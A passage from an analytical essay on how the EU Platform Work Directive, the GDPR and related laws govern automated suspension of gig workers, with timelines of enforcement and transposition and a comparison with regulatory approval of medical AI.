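The Directive's definition of platform work includes people who have a contract only with an intermediary, and Article 3 requires member states to give them the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly. Where appropriate, the platform and the intermediary must share liability, so that a driver could claim the full amount from either. How well this works will depend on national laws. The European Trade Union Confederation's advice on writing the Directive into national law (ETUC, 2026) includes a separate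 part on intermediaries and a list of warning signs to look for in draft legislation.

A fleet company may also make Article 22 easier to apply. A platform that supplies scores to a fleet is in much the same position as SCHUFA, which supplied scores to lenders. If the fleet almost always dismisses drivers with bad scores, the platform's score could itself count as the automated decision.

Fleet companies often exist for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In Germany, for example, Uber works with licensed hire-car firms because transport law requires a licence. A platform's use of fleet companies is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to avoid human review rules, unless it moves drivers to them after those rules take effect.

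### Which workers are business users

Article 11(5) of the Directive also excludes some workers from the whole article on human review. It applies to anyone who is a "business user" under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), a law written mainly for traders who depend on online marketplaces. These workers lose the Directive's rights to an explanation and a review.

A self-employed person counts as a business user only if they offer goods or services to consumers for business purposes through an online intermediation service. That service must help the two sides start direct transactions, and it must be an "information society service", which roughly means a service supplied electronically and at a distance.

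Two rulings by the Court of Justice help in applying the last condition. In 2017, the Court held that Uber's service in Barcelona was a transport service, not an information society service, because Uber had decisive influence over how drivers worked. In 2020, it reached the opposite conclusion about a Romanian app that connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers and did not set their fares. Both cases interpreted a term that the 2019 regulation uses, though neither concerned the regulation itself.

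| Worker | Who sells to the consumer | Business user? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed cleaner who sets their own price | The cleaner | Very likely |
| Licensed taxi driver who takes bookings through an app | The driver | Probably |
| Ride-hailing driver whose fares and conditions the app sets | The driver on paper, but the app controls the service | Doubtful |
| Food courier whom the platform pays per delivery | The platform or the restaurant | Probably not |
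| Driver employed by a fleet company | The fleet company | No |

The exclusion therefore probably covers fewer drivers and couriers than the phrase "business user" suggests. A platform could try to widen it by writing contracts in which each courier sells deliveries directly to customers. But to argue that it only connects couriers with customers, the platform would have to give up much of its control over prices and working methods. If it kept that control, a court might find that the couriers were employees, who would not be business users because they do not run their own businesses.

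Legislators had already recognized in 2019 that the definition of a business user might encourage bogus self-employment, in which a company labels its employees as independent contractors. The regulation required the Commission to examine whether it did.

*EU acts on platform work* (2024), from the legal blog *Global Workplace Law & Policy*, presented the regulation of platform work as part of a group of digital laws that help to free European social law from competition law. Article 11(5) does the opposite for some self-employed workers, because it sends them back to a law about fair trading.

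### What the older regulation offers instead

A business user still has some protection, and in one respect it is better than the Directive's. A platform that ends its service to a business user must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance, while the Directive sets no notice period. At the $900 a week that Steve McDougall earned, 30 days of continued work would be worth almost $3,900.

The exceptions to the notice period cover many of the usual grounds for deactivating drivers. The period does not apply when a driver has repeatedly breached the platform's terms or when national law allows immediate termination for an urgent reason. The recitals list fraud and safety as examples of when these exceptions may apply.

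A platform that restricts or suspends a business user must give reasons by the time the decision takes effect. Business users can complain free of charge through an internal system, and the platform must reply individually within a "reasonable" time. The regulation does not require a human to handle the complaint, and the platform can keep its decision in force while the complaint is pending. Small companies are exempt from running a complaints system. Larger platforms must also name at least two outside mediators and pay a reasonable share of the cost of mediation.

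The regulation, unlike the Directive, also requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, their main types, the average time taken and combined information on the outcomes. If a platform reported drivers' complaints about suspensions separately, researchers could calculate something close to a reversal rate.

These rights may not last. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes to repeal the regulation but keep the definition of a business user and the articles on suspension and complaints until 31 December 2032. The mediation rules would end sooner. After 2032, platforms might argue that business users are still excluded from the Directive's review, even though the rights that substituted for it have ended. Drivers could answer that an exclusion based on a repealed definition has no effect. Legislators could avoid the dispute by amending the exclusion in Article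 11(5) before then.

The proposal is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament did not yet have a position four days later.

### Why a human must probably still decide

Article 11(5) excludes business users only from "this Article", which covers the right to a review. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions is in Article 10(5), which protects every "person performing platform work", whatever their contract. On a plain reading, a self-employed taxi driver who is a business user can still insist that a human decide on a suspension, but cannot use the Directive to demand a review afterwards.

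A platform's best counter-argument comes from recital 54, which states that the older regulation should prevail for business users with regard to "the human review of significant decisions". A platform could claim that this phrase includes the original decision. The argument is weak because the Directive separates "Human oversight" (the title of Article 10) from "Human review" (the title of Article 11), and a recital cannot create an exception that the articles do not contain. The older regulation also has no rule on who must make a decision, so nothing in it can prevail over Article 10(5).

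Article 22 of the GDPR also continues to protect business users, because the older regulation leaves data-protection law intact. The gap in the Directive therefore mainly makes mistakes harder to correct. It does not clearly permit platforms to automate the suspension itself.

### A courier with 80 per cent fewer offers

Suppose a self-employed food courier who is not a business user receives 100 offers a week, accepts half of them and earns €5 for each, or €250 a week. After a few bad ratings lower the courier's score, the account stays open, but the software sends only 20 offers a week. Even if the courier accepts all of them, weekly income falls to €100. Over four weeks the loss is €600, about as much as the courier would lose in a 17-day suspension.

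Platforms do use scores to distribute work, as the Italian data-protection authority found at Foodinho. Some workers Kumar and Narayanan interviewed thought their app favoured people who worked longer hours or had recently joined. They could not see how the app assigned work, so their impressions are weaker evidence than the Italian findings.

Under Article 22, the courier has a good but uncertain case. No human took part, and losing 60 per cent of income is serious. The platform could argue that it made hundreds of decisions about individual orders, none of them significant, but under the SCHUFA ruling the courier's score may itself be the decision. The Amsterdam appeal rulings, which classed ride assignment as an automated decision, also help the courier.

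The platform might then rely on the exception for contracts. Automatic dispatch may well be necessary, because nobody could assign thousands of meals by hand before they got cold. That does not mean the platform needs to cut one courier's offers by 80 per cent because of a few ratings. If a court accepted the exception anyway, the courier could still ask for human intervention.

The cut could fall under the Directive in two ways. It limits the courier's access to assignments, which the recitals count as a restriction. Article 10(5) also covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment", and a loss equal to a 17-day suspension seems a natural example. If either argument succeeds, the platform broke the law by letting software make the cut.

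A platform would reply that every dispatch system sends some couriers more work than others. If each reduction counted as a restriction, a person would have to approve thousands of small changes a day, which legislators can hardly have intended. This objection is reasonable for a 5 per cent drop in work but much less persuasive for an 80 per cent drop, especially when the software lowered the courier's priority because of a personal score. A court would probably require a human decision in that case, but the Directive gives no percentage at which the duty begins.

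Because there is no threshold, the software could restrict the courier's work gradually. If it cut offers by 5 per cent every week, they would be down 80 per cent after about 31 weeks, though no single cut would look like a restriction. Recital 49 helps a little by extending the right to an explanation to "a set of decisions" and even "the lack of a decision". The courier could therefore ask why orders had stopped coming, but a court would still have to decide when the small cuts added up to something a human should have approved.

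If the courier were a business user, Article 11 would not apply, but the courier could still use the older regulation. Under its recitals, lowering a trader's ranking, or "dimming", can count as a restriction. The courier could argue that lower priority in the queue for orders is the same thing and demand reasons for it.

### Telling avoidance from other changes

A courier's offers can fall by 80 per cent for ordinary reasons, such as students returning to the city and signing up, a large restaurant leaving the app, or demand dropping after a holiday. The simplest check is to compare the courier with others who worked in the same area at the same hours. If everyone's offers fell by about 80 per cent, the score is probably not the cause. If only low-scoring couriers lost work, the platform treated them differently, though perhaps for a legitimate commercial reason.

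Evidence of avoidance would have to connect the change with the law. The most informative signs would be these:

- the platform cuts low-scoring workers' offers in countries with a human decision rule, but continues to suspend similar workers elsewhere;
- the cuts begin shortly before or after the rule takes effect;
- they mainly affect workers whom the software would previously have suspended;
- internal messages give the cost of human review, or the wish to avoid it, as a reason.

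The last sign would be the best evidence of intent. The other three could show that the law had changed the platform's behaviour even if nobody there thought of it as avoidance. A product manager may, for example, choose the option that needs fewer staff. Article 10(5) does not mention motive, so motive does not affect whether a human had to make the decision.

Researchers would need to measure lost work, not just suspensions. If a worker's account is blocked for a share *s* of the time, and offers fall by a share *r* while it is open, the share of offers lost is

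*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Before a new law, a platform might block flagged workers 40 per cent of the time and send them normal offers otherwise, so they would lose 40 per cent of their offers. Afterwards, it might block them only 10 per cent of the time but send them a third fewer offers when they are online. Time under suspension would fall by three quarters, but the workers would still lose 40 per cent of their offers. Counting only suspensions would therefore make the law seem much more effective than it was.

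Platforms hold the necessary records, and the Directive makes some of them accessible. Platforms must tell workers before changing these systems in ways that affect their working conditions, which should reveal when a score starts to influence offers. They must also list the intermediaries they use and update the list at least every six months, or every year for small and medium-sized platforms if national law allows it. In a dispute, a court can order a platform to disclose its dispatch logs. None of these rules requires platforms to publish how offers vary with workers' scores.

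Workers can also request their data under the GDPR, as Uber drivers have done to defend their rights. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data-protection rights. If the changes made such requests harder, workers would also find it harder to prove hidden reductions in their work.

The Commission must review the Directive by 2 December 2029, paying particular attention to intermediaries and to the legal presumption that some platform workers are employees. It does not have to give reduced offers or the exclusion of business users the same attention, but it can examine them. It could ask platforms for data on offers and suspensions from before the Directive took effect, broken down by score, country and month. Platforms may have deleted the oldest records by 2029 unless authorities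 soon ask for them to be kept.

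## Whether the law came before or after automation

Europe restricted automated decisions about workers before gig platforms existed. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their reliability or performance at work. Uber started in 2009, the GDPR replaced the 1995 law in May 2018, and the Platform Work Directive followed. The general rule therefore came before automated deactivation, but the large penalties and platform-specific rules came after it.

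### Eight years from rule to fine

| Date | Event | Time since the GDPR began to apply |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply; the Dutch authority's findings against Uber start in the same year | – |
| 2020 | A human rights group complains to the French authority; drivers sue in Amsterdam | About 2 years |
| December 2021 | The Commission proposes the Platform Work Directive | 3.5 years |
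| 2022 | Last incidents in the Dutch case | About 4 years |
| April 2023 | The Amsterdam appeal court rules against Uber | 4.9 years |
| October 2024 | The EU adopts the Directive | 6.4 years |
| August 2026 | The Dutch authority fines Uber €825 million | 8.2 years |
| 2 December 2026 | Deadline for transposition, which most member states miss | 8.5 years |

The fine came about six years after the complaint, and the Directive's deadline falls almost five years after its proposal. The practice seems to have ended sooner, after about four years, while the Dutch authority was investigating.

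The authority's findings may start in 2018 only because the GDPR took effect that year. Uber could already have been suspending drivers automatically under the 1995 rule, when the maximum fine in Britain was £500,000. If so, the GDPR did not make the company stop, although Uber might have automated more without it.

Whether eight years is slow depends on how fast the technology spreads. If adoption grows evenly over *T* years and the institution acts after *L* years, the share of adoption that has happened by then is *L* ÷ *T*, up to 100 per cent.

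| Years the technology takes to spread | Share in place after 4 years | Share in place after 8.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 21% |
| 20 | 20% | 41% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Real adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so the early shares would be lower. Even so, the table shows how much Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about institutions depends on their forecast of slow diffusion. If AI takes decades to spread, as electricity did, a regulator that needs eight years to act can still do so before most of the change happens. But a platform can apply a new deactivation rule to every driver in a country with one software update, long before such a regulator acts.

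### Four countries on time

Haász (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444 that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia transposed the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia on 1 December, the day Lithuania's parliament adopted its law.

| Country | Status | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | In force since 2 December 2026 | July draft: only a human may restrict, suspend or end the work relationship or close the account; otherwise the decision is void |
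| Estonia | Adopted in autumn 2026 | August bill: software alone may not block a worker's access |
| Lithuania | Adopted on 1 December; applies from January | Platforms must ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions |
| Slovakia | President signed in October; applies from 2 December | The Directive obliges Slovakia to include a human decision rule |

Italy's version could have the most practical effect. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) reports that Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on the deadline and that an algorithm can no longer decide a rider's future at work. According to Radiocor's *Lavoro*, the July draft voided any suspension that a human had not decided and entitled workers to a written explanation within 15 days of asking. If the final decree keeps that clause, a rider suspended by software can ask a court to treat the suspension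 as though it had never happened. That helps the rider more than a fine, which goes to the state. However, like the Directive, the clause sets no minimum level of scrutiny.

Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said the government would add no national requirements to the Directive's minimum, as Tähismaa (2026) reported in *Valitsus*. Under the bill, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and, in justified cases, claim damages. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the Lithuanian parliament's human rights committee, said Lithuania was going slightly further than the minimum. ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reports that the law passed by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It will take effect in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. In Slovakia, platforms must also report their number of workers, and those workers' earnings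 and hours, to the national labour inspectorate, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026).

These laws are too new to have changed any figures. *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, and Wolt, a Finnish delivery company, did not foresee serious changes from Estonia's bill and thought they could operate as before. Their staff may already decide every suspension, the companies may expect a quick approval to be enough, or they may have been thinking mainly of employment status. In any of these cases, they did not expect the human decision rule to burden them much.

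### Late governments and waiting workers

On deadline day, Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu urged member states to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also reports that the Commission had already spent two years helping governments through an expert group and workshops, some of which included platform companies. There is no sign yet of legal action over this Directive.

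When a country misses a deadline, the Commission usually starts by sending a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. In September 2026 it sent such letters to 18 countries over parts of the electricity market rules alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Between 2012 and 2023 member states missed 5,902 of 20,076 transposition deadlines, or 29 per cent, a figure cited in *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on Philipp Dunkel's personal blog, Thoughts of European. Dunkel also writes that since 2018 the Commission has taken about a year and a half on average to handle such cases before any reach the Court of Justice. At that pace, the first cases over the Platform Work Directive would get there around the middle of 2028, ten years after the GDPR began to apply.

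The fines are small for a national government. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per inhabitant, for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7.2 million a year) over a directive on work-life balance. Lost revenue gives governments a stronger financial reason to act. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions in this sector.

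A courier in a country that missed the deadline for transposing the Directive cannot use it against a platform, because settled case law lets people invoke an untransposed directive against the state but not against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that contradicts it. If software suspends a courier in Paris this week, the courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but the platform can rely on the article's exceptions. The courier could also sue the French state for harm caused by its delay, though the case might take years.

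### Why governments are late

The reported disputes are mostly about whether platform workers are employees. The Directive presumes they are if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. France has the opposite presumption for registered platform workers, so it would have to undo part of its system. In September 2026, its labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, said France would miss the deadline and probably could not pass a law before the presidential term ended. Parliament's session ends in February 2027, and the election is in April.

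Germany was the only country to abstain when the member states adopted the Directive in October 2024, and none voted against it. By late September 2026, Germany had not published a draft bill. In the autumn the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked the federal government to produce one before the deadline and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a ban on subcontracted labour, as do unions. The platforms are lobbying against it.

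Other governments could not reach agreement at home. Finland's employment ministry sent a draft law out for comment in July 2026 after a working group of officials, employers and unions failed to agree, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (2026). Portugal's parliament rejected a labour reform that would have written the EU directive into national law. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

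The platforms' public objections have also been about employment. When the Commission proposed the Directive in 2021, Uber said it would put thousands of jobs at risk and hurt small businesses. None of these governments or companies seems to have given the human decision rule as its reason for delay. The rule is late because it is in the same law as a much more expensive reform. A separate law on suspensions might have passed sooner, though it would have lost the support of people who cared mainly about employment status.

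### Proposals to loosen the rules

While most member states were failing to add the new rule, the Commission was trying to relax Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus. Its amendment would let a company rely on the article's exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. The amendment is still being negotiated, so the current text of Article 22 still applies.

The amendment would matter most in countries that have not transposed the Directive. In Italy, a platform would still need a human to suspend a courier even if Article 22 changed. In France or Germany, where Article 22 is the main protection against an automated suspension, a platform could more easily argue that its contract with the courier justifies automating the decision. The courier would then have only a right to human review afterwards. If the Omnibus passes before these countries transpose the Directive,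 their workers will temporarily have weaker protection than they had in 2018.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an example of regulation, classes AI as high-risk if it helps to dismiss workers, monitor them or assign tasks based on their behaviour. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, and employers must assign competent staff to do so. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for these systems, nine and a half years after the GDPR began to apply.

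Even then, the AI Act may leave out many deactivations, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Uber Eats' 85 per cent rating threshold looks like such a rule, as does a fixed limit on cancelled rides, though Article 22 of the GDPR covers both.

Britain has loosened its rules further than the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. A company may now let software alone make most significant decisions if it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter rule remains mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, which can include the biometric data in a face check. An ordinary suspension over low ratings used to require a human decision, with some exceptions. Now software can make that decision, and a human must review it if the worker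 asks.

This change offers an unusually good test of whether the old rule had limited automation by platforms. If Uber automated more suspensions in Britain after February 2026 but not in the Netherlands, and the two countries had followed similar trends before, the old rule probably had an effect. If automation in Britain didn't increase, either the rule had done little to limit it or Uber preferred to keep one process for both countries. Researchers would need monthly figures on whether a person or software decided each suspension, and no platform publishes them.

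### Medical devices and approval before use

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of medical devices, the order is reversed. In the United States, a company normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that counts as a medical device. It must produce evidence first, and it loses sales while it waits. A gig platform, by contrast, can switch on its deactivation software immediately, and a worker or an authority must later show that something is wrong.

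Prior approval delays each medical AI product by months and keeps out some weak ones, but doctors still get new tools every year. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them through a route that requires the company to show its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. The agency also lets companies get approval in advance for certain software changes, so they don't have to apply again for each of those updates.

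Narayanan and Kapoor use a sepsis tool to show the need for caution. Epic, a large supplier of health-records software, provided that tool to hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance. It was already in wide use by 2021, when independent researchers at the University of Michigan published evidence of its poor accuracy. The episode looks a lot like the history of automated deactivation, even though it happened in a heavily regulated profession. Medicine may be slow to adopt AI overall, but a product that falls outside the approval requirement can still spread before anyone checks it properly.

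Prior approval is easiest to justify where errors are frequent, severe or hard to reverse. Suppose deactivation software would wrongly suspend 100 workers a month. If an authority spends a year examining it before use and finds the fault, the software suspends nobody wrongly, but the platform misses some fraud that year. If an authority steps in only after four years, as in the Dutch case, the software will have made 4,800 wrongful suspensions. If it makes only two such mistakes a month, the total after four years is 96, and a year of undetected fraud may well do more harm than that. A platform can also at least reopen a wrongly suspended account, whereas the harm from a bad implant may be frequent, severe and hard to reverse.

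### Firms built around software

If a hospital does nothing about AI, its doctors and nurses continue to make the decisions. To introduce a new tool, the hospital has to buy it, connect it to its records, train the staff and persuade them to use it. Every obstacle, including a legal one, leaves people making the decisions for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion fits this kind of organisation well.

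A gig platform that does nothing usually stays automated. It has thousands of workers who never meet a supervisor, and its software already records their locations, ratings and cancellations. To add human review, the platform has to hire reviewers, write instructions for them and give them time. A slow court or the late transposition of a directive into national law therefore delays human review and leaves the automation in place. Slow institutions protect existing practice on platforms as they do in hospitals, but on platforms that practice is already automated.

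Platforms can also change their operations quickly when a rule works against them. In Europe, courts classed the worker as an employee in most disputes over employment status, and the platforms then changed how they organised the work, according to Деловые ведомости's *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (2026), which summarises a legal analysis for an Estonian research centre. A company that can redesign its contracts after losing in court can presumably redesign its suspension process too. It may let people make real decisions about suspensions, or it may stop suspending low-scoring workers and offer them fewer jobs instead.

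Despite these differences, a law enforced after the fact can still work against such firms. A software company can stop a practice as fast as it started it, without having to retrain hundreds of departments as hospitals would. Once Uber decided to end automatic suspensions in Europe, it could change the process centrally. The weakness of late enforcement is that the practice continues until the law is enforced.

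### How far the gig record generalises

This history is less of a problem for the normal-technology view than the dates suggest. The practice the Dutch authority challenged did end. Much of the software also seems to have applied simple rules, which fits the essay's observation that organisations rely on old, simple methods for consequential decisions.

But if, as this defence implies, simple software can take away a worker's income without counting against the theory, then slow diffusion of advanced AI offers such workers little protection. Uber Eats did not need a modern model to put Umair Ayyub's account at risk over 20 bad ratings. Face recognition is also an exception to the pattern, because it is modern AI and platforms were using it to lock people out by 2021, in countries where data-protection law restricted both automated decisions and the use of biometric data.

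In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a critique of the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast, including among professionals such as doctors. A doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy it or for a regulator to approve it. Gig platforms avoided institutional delay for a different reason, which is that the companies were new and had no older process to replace. Both cases suggest that the essay's speed limits depend on an organisation standing between the technology and its use.

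Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in 2025, in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, that a tool's availability is a poor measure of how much people use it. They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on a given day. This is a fair answer about individual users, who must each learn what a new tool is good for, but it works less well for deactivation. The workers affected don't choose whether to adopt the software, because the platform adopts it once for the entire workforce.

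In a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project that November, the two authors accepted that AI would stop being a normal technology if it became able to do practically everything people can. The gig record offers little evidence about that possibility, because it covers software with narrow powers that company managers could switch off.

| | Deactivation on a gig platform | Cleared device in a hospital | Doctor's own use of a chatbot |
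|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an authority before use | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Older human process in place | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides to start using it | The platform, for everyone | The hospital | The doctor |
| Who bears most of the cost of a mistake | The worker | The patient, and the hospital if it is liable | The patient, and the doctor if they are liable |

The gig evidence should transfer best to decisions that share the features in the first column. Close matches include an online marketplace suspending a small seller and a payment app freezing a customer's account. In both, the company runs on software, needs nobody's permission to add a rule, and loses little when it wrongly excludes one person. The evidence is a much weaker guide to surgery, aviation or nuclear power, where authorities license equipment in advance and a mistake can ruin the operator. It is also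 a poor guide to courts and welfare offices, which have older human processes but can often leave the person concerned to bear the harm from an error.

Gig work also suggests that regulators act late when mistakes harm scattered individuals, partly because regulators depend on those people to find each other and complain.

More capable AI could make the human decision rule more restrictive. When software only flags possible fraud, a platform that wants to hear the driver's side needs a person anyway, so the rule requires little that a careful company wouldn't already do. A language model could interview the driver in any language at any hour, compare the answers with the trip records and write the reasons for the decision. If it made fewer mistakes than a hurried employee, the requirement to wait for a human would hold back a valuable system, and platforms would have a much better argument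 for abolishing it than they had in 2018.
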